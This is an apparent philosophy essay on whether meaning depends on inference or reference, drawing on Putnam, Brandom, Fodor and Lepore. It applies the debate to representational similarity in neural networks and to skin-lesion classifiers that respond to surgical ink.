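It is less clear that perception and action rule out the shift from cats to cherries. A woman says "Felix is here" when the cat comes in. After the shift, her sentence is about the cherry, but it is true in the same situations, so she still says it when it is true. If she decides to stroke Felix, she strokes the cat. We could reinterpret "stroke" as well, so that "I am stroking Felix" is still true when she does. This would be a perverse interpretation when her hand is on a cat. But to rule it out, we have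 to assume that a word usually refers to what people look at and touch when they use it. This is an assumption about reference and isn't itself an inference in the web.

Brandom, in *A Social Route from Reasoning to Representing*, tries to explain reference by asking what people are doing when they say what somebody else's claim is about. Suppose a shaman says that drinking a liquor made from the bark of a certain tree prevents malaria. We can report this in two ways:

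- He believes *that* the liquor from the bark of that tree prevents malaria.
- He believes *of* quinine that it prevents malaria.

Philosophers call the report with "that" *de dicto* and the one with "of" *de re*. The *de dicto* report uses only terms the shaman would accept. The *de re* report relies on the speaker's own belief that the liquor is quinine, though the shaman may never have heard of quinine. Brandom's rule is roughly that if you think someone is committed to "*t* is *F*", and you accept that *t* is *t*′, you can say that she claims of *t*′ that it is *F*. The *de re* report is useful because we may have no idea whether the liquor prevents malaria but know a good deal about quinine.

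Brandom gives a similar account of actions. Nicole mistakes a cow for a deer. Her intention to shoot a deer explains why she pulls the trigger, but to predict what she will hit, it is more useful to say that she intends, of that cow, to shoot it.

On this account, both kinds of report describe the same belief but differ in who is responsible for which part of the description. Brandom thinks that words like "of" and "about" express this difference between one person's commitments and another's. *A deflationist theory of intentionality?* (2008) compares his account to deflationist theories of truth. Brandom himself thinks that when we call a claim true, we endorse it rather than attribute a property to it.

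Brandom's account describes such reports well, but a referentialist will say that the shaman's belief was about quinine before anyone reported it. Brandom can agree, since he accepts that the liquor is quinine. If another speaker thought it was aspirin, he could explain why she was wrong. But he can explain how "quinine" refers to quinine when he uses the word only by describing another report, in which somebody uses her own words. A deflationist would say that there is nothing more to explain. But somebody worried by Putnam's argument wants to know why "quinine" doesn't refer to something else, and the argument also applies to the words used in the reports.

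### Can relations between sentences be enough?

*Hyper-inferentialism* is the view that meaning depends only on relations between sentences. Most philosophers think it cannot account for words like "red", and nearly everyone thinks Brandom rejects it. In *How to Be a Hyper-Inferentialist*, Simonelli (2023) argues that Brandom is a hyper-inferentialist and that every inferentialist has to be one.

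Simonelli's argument concerns the rule that if you see a red ball, you are entitled to say "The ball is red". An inferentialist is supposed to explain what it is for something to be red by giving the rules for "red". But this rule mentions red balls, so we can't understand the explanation unless we already know what it is for something to be red. Simonelli concludes that an inferentialist who includes the rule is arguing in a circle.

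He replaces it with inferences about other people. Suppose we want to know whether Nina can report the colour of the ball:

1. The ball is red, the lighting is good, and the ball is in front of Nina. So she is positioned to see that the ball is red.
2. She is also good at telling colours. So she sees that the ball is red.
3. So she knows that the ball is red.

Anyone who draws the last conclusion is committed to the claim that the ball is red and treats Nina as entitled to make it. Nina just looks at the ball. Somebody else makes the inferences, and none of them goes from a ball to a sentence.

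The obvious worry is that a web of inferences would leave our thoughts, in John McDowell's phrase, "spinning in the void". Simonelli replies that his theory is meant to explain only what "red" means. How Nina knows that the ball is red is a separate question, and he can answer that she sees it. Why the word has its rules is another question, which belongs to *metasemantics*, the study of why words mean what they do. In answering that question, he is willing to talk about things in the world. For example, we treat "It's a ball" as ruling out "It's a cube" partly because we respond to balls with "ball" and to cubes with "cube", and nothing is both.

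These distinctions answer the charge that hyper-inferentialists can't allow the world to affect how we speak. They also give Simonelli an advantage over the tracking theories that Mendelovici criticised. Although he thinks nothing is really red, he can still explain what "red" means by what follows from calling something red. But the shift preserves every relation between sentences, including sentences about what Nina sees. If anything makes "ball" refer to balls, Simonelli has to find it in metasemantics, where he would need the kind of causal explanation Dretske and Fodor were looking for.

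His charge of circularity isn't decisive either. We could describe the things that entitle Nina to say "red" by the light they reflect, without using the word "red". Simonelli thinks scientific terms need an inferentialist explanation too, so the same question would arise about "light". But a theory isn't circular just because it has to use some words to explain others.

### What would keep two factors together?

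We could avoid choosing between inference and reference by saying that meaning includes both. Ned Block's two-factor theory does this, and Fodor and Lepore say in *Brandom's Burdens* that most theories that explain concepts by people's abilities do too. On such a theory, having the concept of a dog means being able to infer that a dog is an animal and to apply the concept to dogs when conditions are good. Fodor and Lepore complain that Brandom's account almost leaves out the ability to apply concepts. This seems unfair, since Brandom calls reliable responses and inferences "equally essential" to concepts like "red".

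Putnam, in a longer version of his 1973 paper, proposed that the meaning of "water" includes both a stereotype, such as being colourless and thirst-quenching, and the liquid that the word refers to. This neatly describes the case of the two women in 1750, who have the same stereotype but refer to different liquids.

In 1992 Fodor and Lepore asked what keeps the two factors together. If they are independent, it seems a sentence could have the inferential role of "4 is a prime number" but be true if and only if water is wet. Nobody could understand such a sentence, and a theory of meaning should explain why there aren't any.

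One answer is that the factor in the head determines what a word would refer to in each environment. Aydede notes that Fodor himself once defended this idea, which we can write as

narrow content: contexts → references.

"Narrow content" is the part of the content that the two women share, a function from their surroundings to what their words refer to. If they both use "water" for the liquid in the lakes around them, this function gives H2O on Earth and XYZ on Twin Earth. It works like Kaplan's rule for "that". But we need a reason to think that the women have this function and not a stranger one, such as one that gives cherries on Earth. Putnam's argument suggests that their inferences alone can't provide that reason.

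A more promising answer is that people adjust their inferences to the things they talk about. Someone who expected dogs to lay eggs would be disappointed and would stop inferring it. Fodor and Lepore make a related point against Brandom, who gives the inference from lightning to thunder as an example of a material inference. They object that this inference is good because of the laws of meteorology, not because of a rule of language. If understanding a word meant mastering every good inference of this kind, they add, "only God has any concepts." This is a fair objection to requiring speakers to master every such inference. But if good inferences about lightning depend on what lightning does, it is no accident that the word's inferential role fits its reference. This explanation suits Fodor better than Brandom, however, because it starts from what "lightning" refers to.

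### Price's two kinds of representation

Huw Price thinks that much of this dispute comes from using the word "representation" for two different things. In his terms, something *e-represents* a feature of its environment when it tracks that feature, as a fuel gauge tracks the level of petrol. Something *i-represents* when it plays the right role in a system of inferences. The parrot's squawk e-represents red but doesn't i-represent anything. "7 is a prime number" i-represents something, because we can give reasons for it and draw conclusions from it, but it doesn't seem to track anything in our surroundings. Price thinks it is a mistake to assume that every meaningful claim gets its content by tracking part of the world.

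With this distinction, Dretske and Brandom could accept both descriptions of the parrot and stop arguing about whether it "really" represents red. The distinction also helps with moral claims. Expressivists about morality think that "Stealing is wrong" doesn't represent the world in any interesting sense, and Price has argued that they should say the same about all claims. Simpson (2023), in *Should expressivists go global?*, argues that Price's reasons for extending the view fail. If Simpson is right, we can accept that moral claims have inferential roles without tracking anything, and still think that "There's a dog" represents the world in a way that "Stealing is wrong" doesn't.

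But the main disagreement is about words like "dog" and "water", which both track things and have a place in reasoning. Dretske and Fodor think tracking at least partly explains what claims containing these words are about, while Brandom starts from the reasoning. We can't settle this disagreement by distinguishing the two kinds of representation. When the woman from 1750 calls a glass of XYZ "water", we can say that her word has the same role in inference as her double's but has tracked a different liquid, and we still have to decide whether she has made a mistake, and why.

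## If meaning depends on the whole web, can two systems mean the same thing?

The two women in Putnam's example make exactly the same inferences with "water". Real people never match so closely. Suppose Maya believes that dogs are dangerous and Tom believes that they aren't. When they hear that there is a dog in the garden, Maya infers that something dangerous is there and Tom doesn't. If a word's meaning depends on the inferences people make with it, Maya and Tom seem to mean different things by "dog".

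### From inferential role to holism

*Meaning holism* is the view that what an expression means depends on its links to all or most of the others. Fodor and Lepore, in *Why Meaning (Probably) Isn't Conceptual Role*, set out how inferentialists arrive at it:

1. The meaning of an expression depends at least partly on its inferential relations.
2. There is no principled distinction between the inferential relations that contribute to its meaning and those that don't.
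3. So its meaning depends on all of them.

The second premise comes from Quine, who attacked the idea of *analytic* truths, which are true because of their meaning alone. "Dogs are animals" seems a better candidate than "Dogs are dangerous". Quine looked for a difference in how people use the two kinds of sentence, such as an unwillingness ever to give up the first kind, but found none that separated them.

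If the conclusion is true, Maya and Tom mean different things by "dog". Maya's inference is also part of the role of "dangerous", so they mean different things by that word, and then by every word linked to it.

Communication then looks impossible. When Maya says "There's a dog in the garden", the belief Tom forms isn't the one she expressed. They can't disagree either. If she says "Dogs are dangerous" and he says "Dogs aren't dangerous", they don't contradict each other, just as a zoologist who says that bats have wings doesn't contradict a cricketer who says that they don't. Maya can't even change her mind. If she meets a lot of friendly dogs and stops making the inference from "dog" to "dangerous", her word "dog" has changed meaning, so the sentence she now rejects doesn't express the belief she used to hold.

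Fodor and Lepore admit that the argument has the form of a slippery slope. Nobody can draw a principled line between tall and short people, but it doesn't follow that everyone is tall. An inferentialist could therefore say that only some inferences matter to meaning, without being able to say exactly which. But unless we know whether the inference from "dog" to "dangerous" is one that matters, we can't tell whether Maya and Tom disagree about dogs or just use the word differently.

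### Brown cows

Some inferentialists might accept these consequences, but Fodor and Lepore have another objection that doesn't depend on them. The usual explanation of how people understand new sentences is that language is *compositional*, which means that, idioms aside, the meaning of a complex expression depends only on the meanings of its parts and how they fit together.

Fodor and Lepore argue that inferential roles don't compose, meaning that the role of a phrase isn't determined by the roles of its words and how they're combined. Suppose you believe that brown cows are dangerous, but not that cows in general are, or that brown things are. From "It's a brown cow" you can infer "It's an animal", because of what you infer from "cow", and "It isn't green", because of what you infer from "brown". You will also infer "It's dangerous", but this inference doesn't seem to come from either word.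 If meanings compose and inferential roles don't, meanings can't be inferential roles.

They make the same point about theories that define inferential roles by degrees of belief. We can add numbers to their example. In one case, there are 1,000 cows and 1,000 brown things, with ten brown cows included in both totals. Nine of the brown cows are dangerous and nothing else is, so the chance of being dangerous is 0.9% for a cow, 0.9% for a brown thing and 90% for a brown cow. In a second case, with the same totals, the dangerous things are nine white cows and nine brown bears. The chance is still 0.9% for a cow and for a brown thing, but it is zero for a brown cow. So we can't work out the chance for brown cows from the other two.

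The obvious reply is that only analytic inferences contribute to meaning, and that the inference from "brown cow" to "dangerous" isn't analytic. Fodor and Lepore agree that analytic inferences compose. But an analytic inference is one that is good because of what its words mean, so an inferentialist who uses analyticity to explain meaning is arguing in a circle. Fodor and Lepore say that analyticity, meaning and compositionality all depend on one another.

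Fodor and Lepore conclude that we can't accept all three of these claims: that meaning is inferential role, that meanings compose, and that there is no principled line between analytic inferences and others. This also undermines the argument for holism. If there is such a line, the argument's second premise is false. If there isn't, its first premise is false, provided that meanings compose. So they treat holism as one of several signs that inferentialism is false, not as a consequence we must accept.

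### Can inferential roles compose?

In *Inferentialism and Some of Its Challenges*, Brandom (2007) concedes part of this. We can't infer that an apple is red just from its being ripe or just from its being a McIntosh, but we can from the two together. He thinks languages are compositional only as far as substitution inferences go, and that we may have to investigate the world to find out what else follows from a new sentence. Fodor and Lepore answer that people look at apples to find out whether "Apples are red" is true, not to find out what it means. They seem right about what we ordinarily call understanding, since someone who has never seen a McIntosh can understand "This McIntosh is ripe" without knowing what colour to expect.

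But Brandom may have conceded too much. McCullagh, in *Do inferential roles compose?*, shows how to include the inference about brown cows in the role of the word "brown". We can adopt a rule that lets us replace "brown" with "dangerous", but only in sentences like "Bertha is brown and is a cow". Nearly every inference has limits of this kind. We can infer "John's suit is coloured" from "John's suit is brown", but not "Nothing in Gerald's room is coloured" from "Nothing in Gerald's room is brown". We would need only finitely many such rules, because a person's brain stores only finitely many beliefs, and the rest follow from those.

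Ulf Hlobil and Brandom have since worked out in more detail how roles combine, in *Reasons for Logic, Logic for Reasons* (2024). They begin with *reason relations*, which are facts about what implies what and what rules out what. The role of a sentence *A* has two halves, which we can write as follows, with Γ for any other premises and Δ for any other conclusions:

as a premise: all the pairs (Γ, Δ) for which Γ, *A* ⊢ Δ

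as a conclusion: all the pairs (Γ, Δ) for which Γ ⊢ *A*, Δ

"Not *A*" has the same two halves as *A*, but swapped, and there are also rules for "and", "or" and "if". The rules work even for inferences that an extra premise can spoil. For example, we can infer from "Tweety is a bird" that Tweety flies, but not if we add that Tweety is a penguin.

This is a good reply to the claim that roles can't combine by fixed rules if they depend on a whole web of inferences. The rules start from whole sentences, so they don't break "Bertha is a brown cow" into words. But the rules give the right result if we read it as "Bertha is brown and Bertha is a cow", because part of the role of "Bertha is brown" is that, together with "Bertha is a cow", it implies "Bertha is dangerous".

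Both proposals therefore avoid the brown cow objection by giving "brown" a richer role than Fodor and Lepore had in mind, but this makes communication harder to explain. Two people who disagree about brown cows now give different roles to "brown", and perhaps can't even agree about the colour of a table. McCullagh points out that inferentialists may not be trying to describe meaning as we ordinarily think of it. That is fair, but they still need to explain how people understand each other.

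### Choosing the inferences that count

If only some inferences contributed to the meaning of "dog", Maya and Tom could share those and disagree about the rest. According to Brandom, Sellars proposed counting the inferences that would still be good if things were different. If the coin in your pocket were copper, it would melt at about 1,083°C, so the inference from "copper" to that melting point is part of the concept. Even if every coin in your pocket is copper, a nickel wouldn't turn into copper if you put it there, so the inference from "It's in my pocket" to "It's copper" is not part of the concept.

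This test gives a definite answer without relying on the idea of analytic truth. But it implies that our concepts change whenever we discover a law of nature. Fodor and Lepore object that the people who discovered the specific gravity of water discovered something about water, not about some other thing. They also think the test counts too much as part of a concept. A train due at six would have arrived by now if it had been on time, but that isn't part of the concept of a train.

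Sellars's test does little to show that Maya and Tom share a concept either. Maya thinks the cat next door would be dangerous if it were a dog, so she will count the inference from "dog" to "dangerous" as part of the concept, and Tom won't. If we use the actual laws of nature about dogs instead, they may share a concept, but it could be one that neither of them knows much about.

An inferentialist could also try to revive the idea of analytic inferences. Whiting (2008) recommends this in *Meaning Holism and De Re Ascription* but leaves its defence for another occasion. Defending it won't be easy, because for almost any inference we can imagine someone who rejects it and still understands the words, as Vann McGee understands "if". Brandom instead follows Quine and counts every inference towards meaning, so he has to explain communication in some other way.

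### Talking about the same dogs

Quine's own solution was that people can refer to the same things even when they mean different things. The physicist Ernest Rutherford thought that electrons orbit the nucleus. Physicists today reject this, so on a holistic theory they mean something different by "electron" than he did. But if Rutherford was referring to the same particles as they are, they can still say he was wrong. In the same way, Maya and Tom can disagree because they are both talking about dogs.

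Referentialists and two-factor theorists will accept this. Brandom accepts it too, but he wants to explain reference by inference, using reports of what someone's claim is about. If Maya says "There's a dog in the garden", Tom can work out what follows given her beliefs, and predict that she will stay indoors. He can also work out what follows given his own beliefs, and go out to play with the dog. Brandom thinks that understanding someone is being able to move between these two points of view. He compares it to the dancing of Fred Astaire and Ginger Rogers, who, unlike soldiers marching in step, do different things but share one dance.

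Whiting argues that such reports can't explain communication. In his example, Sophie says "The car is parked in the garage". Someone who believes that this car hit the cat can report:

Sophie claims, of the vehicle that hit the cat, that it is parked in the garage.

But to replace "the car" with "the vehicle that hit the cat", the reporter must already know which car Sophie means, so the replacement can't explain how he understands her. The words "parked in the garage" are also a problem, because if he believes that a thief stole a bicycle from the garage and she doesn't, "garage" has a different role for each of them. If he moved those words to the front too, nothing would follow the final "that", and his sentence would no longer report a claim.

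Brandom could answer part of this by appealing to anaphora. If Beryl says "Jones lied in court", you can reply "He sounds untrustworthy" without knowing anything else about Jones, and your "he" refers to whoever her "Jones" refers to. Whiting replies that you still don't know what Beryl would infer about Jones, so you don't grasp her claim as she does. He thinks Brandom's speakers talk alongside each other without taking part in a shared activity.

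This last complaint seems too harsh, because Tom does take account of Maya's beliefs when he predicts that she will stay indoors. But to predict this, he has to know that she thinks dogs are dangerous, and he presumably learned that by understanding something she said. Brandom's account describes well what people can do once they understand each other, but it is less convincing as an explanation of how they come to understand each other.

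His better answer is to distinguish a concept from a person's conception of it. When you call something copper, you commit yourself to its melting at about 1,083°C, whether or not you have heard of melting points. What follows from your claim depends on what is true about copper, not on what you believe. On this view, Maya and Tom have the same concept of a dog but different conceptions, and at least one of them is wrong about what follows from it. They can therefore disagree, and either can change their mind.

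*Brandom's Burdens* objects that people can differ over norms too. If Maya thinks we ought to infer danger and Tom thinks we oughtn't, we have only replaced the question of which inferences count with the question of which norms do. Brandom can reply that the correct norm doesn't depend on what either of them thinks. But then it depends on what dogs are like, which is very close to explaining the meaning of "dog" by what it refers to. Whiting adds that Brandom often suggests that the correct inferences don't depend on anyone's attitudes, but that his formulations make them depend on how people take things to be. If so, each person's beliefs again determine which inferences are correct, and the problem of whether Maya and Tom mean the same thing returns.

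### Is similar meaning enough?

Perhaps Maya and Tom only need to mean similar things by "dog". They both infer "It's an animal" and "It barks" from "It's a dog", and only a few of their inferences differ. Fodor and Lepore reply that this assumes shared meanings. Maya and Tom share an inference only if they mean the same thing by "animal", and on a holistic theory they don't.

Brandom answers that we can begin with the sounds. Rutherford said "electron" when he talked about lightning, and then said "charge" and "magnetic field", much as a physicist would today. We can therefore match his sounds with today's physicist's and see how far the patterns agree. The two physicists also act alike in some ways, such as avoiding bare metal when it carries a strong current.

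Fodor and Lepore object that this wouldn't work if Rutherford had spoken Latin. That seems wrong, since we could pair Latin words with English ones in whatever way best preserves the pattern. Their stronger objection is that "avoid" already describes a person's intentions, since someone who just happens not to touch a hot stove hasn't avoided it. Brandom is willing to take norms and intentions for granted elsewhere, but here he claimed to describe the similarity without using any notion of meaning.

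Fodor and Lepore also doubt that similar meanings could compose. If "John" only roughly refers to John, they ask, does "John loves Mary" only roughly mean that John loves Mary? This is less worrying than they suggest. A map on which every distance is slightly wrong can still show us roughly how far apart two towns are. But we know what an exact distance would be, and nobody has said what a 90% match between two people's meanings would be.

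### Comparing networks with different weights

Researchers can measure something like this in artificial neural networks. A network turns each input into a pattern of activity, which we can think of as a point in a space with one dimension for each unit. Paul Churchland suggested that a point's content depends on its position relative to the others. Fodor and Lepore objected that this gave no way to compare networks whose units differ in number or in what they respond to.

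In 2000 Aarre Laakso and Garrison Cottrell proposed a solution. They trained small networks to sort colours, varying how they coded the colours and how many internal units the networks had. They then measured the distance between the points for every pair of colours in each network, and calculated how well one network's distances correlated with another's. In symbols, if *aᵢ* and *bᵢ* are the points for colour *i* in the two networks, their measure was

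similarity = corr(‖*aᵢ* − *aⱼ*‖, ‖*bᵢ* − *bⱼ*‖), over all pairs *i*, *j*.

The correlations were high even between networks with different codes or different numbers of units. This is an answer to Fodor and Lepore, because the measure doesn't require the networks to share any contents already. It does require that we can show both networks the same colours, since otherwise we wouldn't know which point in one to compare with which point in the other.

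In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed a much bolder idea, the *Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, which says that networks converge on the same representation of the world as they become more capable, even if some learn only from text and others only from images. To test this, they took 1,024 images with captions from Wikipedia. For each pair, they found the image's ten nearest neighbours in a vision model and the caption's ten nearest neighbours in a language model, then measured the proportion of neighbours that the two lists shared. This proportion was higher for better language models.

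#### Do the models really converge?

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that some measures of similarity inflate the scores of large models. Models with more dimensions can look alike even when their representations are unrelated. Researchers also usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, so deep models have more chances of a good match by luck. To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched the images, and counted only the similarity above the level found with shuffled captions.

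They did this for 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation between a language model's ability and its similarity to vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45 under linear CKA, a common measure of overall similarity, but stayed near 0.85 under the measure based on nearest neighbours. They conclude that models increasingly agree about which things are close together, but not about how far apart they are. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) warns that the measures differ in what they compare as well as in scale, which makes the contrast between their results harder to interpret.

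Even the agreement about neighbours may be rather crude. Among 1,024 images, the nearest neighbour of a photograph of a car may just be the only other vehicle. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with far more images. A vision model and a language model shared 13.5% of their ten nearest neighbours among 1,024 images, but 0.8% among 15 million. With the larger collection, the vision model might pick a car in the same pose, while the language model picks a caption about the same make of car. The size of the collection can't explain the whole drop, because pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 35% and 62% with a similarly enlarged collection.

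When Koepke and colleagues counted the nearest 1% of images as neighbours, instead of the nearest ten, the agreement between vision and language models remained stable, so the models seem to share broad categories. Longer captions increased the agreement, but most of the gain came within the first 100 to 250 words. The 2024 trend would have predicted that better language models match the vision model more closely. Among 55 language models, this no longer held for newer models that did better on tests of reasoning and knowledge, though the trend partly continued on simpler tests of language.

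*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that, among language models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, untrained models with random weights were more alike than trained ones. The untrained models had an average similarity of 0.864, compared with 0.612 for the trained models. The trained models were most alike on hard problems, where their reasoning failed.

### What can geometry show about meaning?

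Nobody thinks the internal states of a network with random weights mean anything. If two such networks can score higher on similarity than two trained ones, a high score is not enough for shared meaning. It may not be necessary either, since Koepke and colleagues cite studies in which networks behaved alike even though their internal representations didn't match.

The scores also don't solve the disjunction problem. If two networks both group foxes with dogs, their geometry could match perfectly whether their states mean "dog" or "dog or fox". *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) similarly argues that the Platonic Representation Hypothesis needs a further account of what determines content, perhaps based on the tasks a system performs. If the two women in 1750 had identical brains, the geometry of their thoughts would also match perfectly, though one was thinking about H2O and the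 other about XYZ. Anders Søgaard has used geometric similarity to argue that language models can refer to things, but he needs an argument that this similarity is enough for reference.

Geometry also differs from inference, since a network might place dogs close to wolves without being able to conclude anything from the fact that something is a dog. Still, such a measure could help explain how Maya and Tom understand each other. If we could compare their brains as we compare networks, we might find that both place dogs close to wolves and far from teapots, and that their disagreement about danger makes only a small difference. Holists would then have a way to say that the two meanings are close. But to say that Maya and Tom disagree about dogs, we would also need to know that both are thinking about dogs. Researchers who compare networks settle that kind of question in advance by choosing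 which pictures to show the networks.

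## Does a trained classifier understand its labels?

An image classifier is a program that sorts pictures into categories such as "dog" and "melanoma". The people who train it choose the pictures and the label for each one, much as a trainer chooses which cards will earn a parrot a nut. Researchers have also taught birds to sort medical images, and the birds make a good comparison because hardly anyone would credit them with medical knowledge.

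### Pigeons that sort breast tissue

In *Pigeons (Columba livia) as Trainable Observers* (2015), Levenson, Krupinski and colleagues taught pigeons to tell malignant breast tissue from harmless tissue. A pigeon pecked at a microscope image on a touchscreen and then at a blue or a yellow button. The correct button earned it a food pellet. After a wrong choice, it saw the same image again until it chose correctly. In 15 days, the first four birds went from 50% correct, no better than guessing, to 85%.

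The researchers then mixed in images the birds had never seen. They gave a bird food whichever button it chose for these images, so that it couldn't learn the answers during the test. The birds got 85% of the new images right, compared with 87% of the familiar ones, so they had learned something about how malignant tissue looks.

Another four pigeons did much worse with X-rays of breast lumps, which even radiologists find hard to classify. After 80 days, two scored about 80% on the training images and the other two about 60%. On new images, the four averaged 50% on the first day and 44% over the next four days. Levenson and colleagues concluded that these birds had only memorised the pictures. If their pecks for "malignant" meant anything, they meant something like "this picture or that one", with all ten malignant training images on the list.

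The successful birds' pecks are harder to interpret. The birds had trouble with one harmless sample that looked rather like cancer because its cells were so densely packed. Their pecks might therefore have meant "cancer" or "densely packed cells", and their success on new images is consistent with both.

### How a network gets its labels

A classifier is usually an artificial neural network, which uses many adjustable numbers called weights to turn the colours of a picture's pixels into a score for each label. During training, a program compares the scores with the labels that people gave the pictures, and changes the weights slightly to reduce a measure of error called the *loss*. After many rounds, the programmers normally stop changing the weights and use the network on new pictures. Its output is a list of numbers, one for each label. People supply the word "melanoma" for one position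 in the list, and the network would work the same way if they called that position "class 1".

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, give a simplified description of what training rewards. A *feature* is any function *f* that assigns a number to a picture *x*, such as how furry it looks. A two-way classifier gives each feature a weight *w* and adds up the results:

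score = *b* + Σ *w* · *f*(*x*)

A positive score means one label and a negative score the other. If *y* is +1 for melanomas and −1 for harmless moles, then

usefulness of *f* = average of *y* · *f*(*x*).

Suppose the training pictures show 1,000 melanomas and 1,000 harmless moles. An irregular border appears on 800 of the melanomas and 200 of the moles. There are purple pen marks on the skin beside 900 of the melanomas and 100 of the moles. If we count each feature as +1 when present and −1 when absent, the border has a usefulness of 0.6 and the pen marks 0.8. Nothing in the loss distinguishes signs of disease from pen marks, so training will favour the pen marks.

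### Purple ink

Dermatologists draw on skin, often to mark a lesion for biopsy. *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019) reports how these markings affected a classifier approved for medical use in Europe. The researchers photographed 107 harmless moles and 23 melanomas before and after drawing on the skin with a surgical marker. The classifier wrongly flagged 17 of the harmless moles without ink, 58 with ink, and 3 when the researchers cropped the ink out of the pictures.

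The classifier found 22 of the 23 melanomas before anyone had drawn on them, so it was detecting more than ink. "Melanoma or ink" fits its behaviour better. A third possibility is that its score represented a doctor's suspicion, since ink and an alarming lesion are both signs that a doctor might be worried. Rulers are another sign, because clinicians measure the lesions that worry them, as *CAMEO* (2026) explains.

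More recent work shows that the problem persists and is less uniform than the 2019 result suggests. In *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models*, Janizek, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied a model that takes both pictures and text. They added purple and blue dots to computer-generated pictures of skin and asked the model about malignancy. The dots made the answer "malignant" more likely on darker skin whether or not the prompt included worked examples, but on lighter skin only when it didn't. If the answer represents "melanoma or ink", it apparently does so only for some patients and some prompts.

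A classifier can also treat a mark on the skin as evidence that a lesion is harmless. *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (2025) mentions a collection of images in which about half the harmless lesions appear with colourful patches, and networks learn to rely on the patches.

Classifiers also respond to things that dermatologists look for. Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals*, used an image generator to vary one feature of a lesion at a time. Increasing the pigmentation, which is on a standard medical checklist, raised the melanoma score in all 21 melanoma classifiers they tested this way on two collections of images. This evidence is limited because the adjustment also strengthened other features, and networks trained on shuffled labels still responded to it about a quarter as strongly.

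It also matters whether a network uses information about a feature or merely carries it. *ICON decomposition* (Rane, Simnacher and colleagues, 2026) compared two networks, one trained with an artificial microscope border on 40% of its melanoma pictures and the other trained without the border. When both were tested on pictures with the border, their early layers carried information about it, but this information had much influence on the output only in the network trained with the border. A *probe*, a small classifier trained to read a given feature from a network's internal activity, misleadingly made the border seem important even in the network trained without it. So finding information about ink inside a classifier wouldn't show that its label is partly about ink.

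### Textures and invisible patterns

In 2019 Robert Geirhos and colleagues tested image networks and people on composite pictures, such as an aeroplane covered in the texture of clocks. They reported that the networks tended to classify the pictures by texture, whereas people tended to use shape.

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, argue that this test was unfair. The texture often filled the background as well as the object, and people answered by clicking on silhouette icons. Burgert and colleagues instead removed one kind of cue at a time. A standard network kept 80% of its accuracy when they smoothed away the texture, but only 28% when they cut each picture into 36 squares and shuffled them. People kept 76% with the shuffled pictures, and so did a newer network trained on images with captions. The older networks therefore seem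 to depend mainly on local shapes, such as the outlines of parts, whereas medical classifiers depend more on colour.

Neither study shows that the label "dog" represents a texture or a local shape. People recognise dogs largely by their shape, but "dog" doesn't mean "dog-shaped thing", and somebody who takes a statue for a dog is wrong. A cue can therefore be evidence that a dog is present without being what "dog" represents. To apply this to the network, we need a reason to say that its label would also be wrong if it classified the statue as a dog.

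Some cues are invisible to people. Ilyas and colleagues altered the pixels of ordinary photographs in ten categories so slightly that the pictures looked the same, but a network gave them different labels. A photograph of a dog might be labelled "cat", for example. They then trained a new network on the altered pictures with these apparently wrong labels. It correctly labelled 63.3% of ordinary test photographs, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% for guessing. The invisible changes must have included patterns that real photographs of cats also contain.

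Crawford, Khanna and colleagues reproduced this result in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) but found that it doesn't explain every such error. Some altered pictures exploit a blind spot in one network and don't fool others trained in the same way. When the researchers slightly cropped, turned or recoloured these pictures, the network went back to the original label about 86% of the time, whereas pictures altered in the usual way kept the false label about 95% of the time.

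When a blind spot causes a network to mislabel a picture "cat", the error is like a thought caused by an electrode, and it would be strange to say that "cat" partly represents whatever caused it. An error caused by patterns that real cats share is more like mistaking a fox for a dog, because the network regularly uses those patterns to tell cats from other things. Cats and these patterns occur together in the training pictures, so the label's success there doesn't settle whether it represents cats or the patterns.

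*Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) asks whether people would use such patterns in their own classifications if they could see them. The answer seems to depend on where the patterns come from. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) distinguishes patterns that are connected to visible features from those that are artefacts of a particular collection of pictures. We might welcome a pattern produced by cats' fur as a new way to recognise cats, but we would treat one that came from the cameras people happened to use like the purple ink.

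### Four verdicts on one classifier

Suppose a classifier trained on the 2,000 skin pictures responds to both irregular borders and ink, so it gives a high melanoma score to a harmless mole that a nurse has circled in purple ink. Whether this is a mistake depends on what the score represents.

On the crude causal theory, the score means something like "melanoma or ink", so it is right about the circled mole. This is the disjunction problem again. Dretske's idea of a learning period clearly applies to a classifier, because training usually ends on a definite day. But the training pictures included 100 inked moles, and ink raised the score during training too. We can call those scores errors only by appealing to the labels people had chosen.

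Fodor's theory doesn't give the score a definite meaning either. Ink would still raise the score if the network stopped responding to borders, and vice versa, so neither connection depends on the other. Ink came to raise the score because it was correlated with melanoma, but Fodor doesn't count that kind of historical dependence.

With a network, we can at least test for the dependence Fodor wanted. The test is an *intervention*, a deliberate change to the network's internal activity to see how the output changes. If removing the response to lesions also removed the response to ink, but removing the response to ink left the response to lesions intact, Fodor would have a reason to say that the score is about lesions. We would still need to know why the score means "melanoma" and not "lesion with an irregular border".

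**Functional accounts.** Training could give a classifier's states functions, as natural selection did for the frog's. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) suggests that the function of a language model's weights depends on how they help to reduce the loss, and the same idea applies to classifiers. During training, a high score reduced the loss when the label was "melanoma". On an account like Millikan's, this suggests that a high score means melanoma and is wrong about the circled mole.

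Neander's theory disagrees with Millikan's about the frog, but it might give the same answer here. A fly's nutrients don't cause it to look small and dark, whereas a melanoma does cause an irregular border. It also causes the ink, because a worried doctor marks the skin. The classifier could therefore respond to melanoma by responding to borders and ink. But sunlight can cause melanoma, so we would need a reason to stop at the disease instead of tracing the causes further back.

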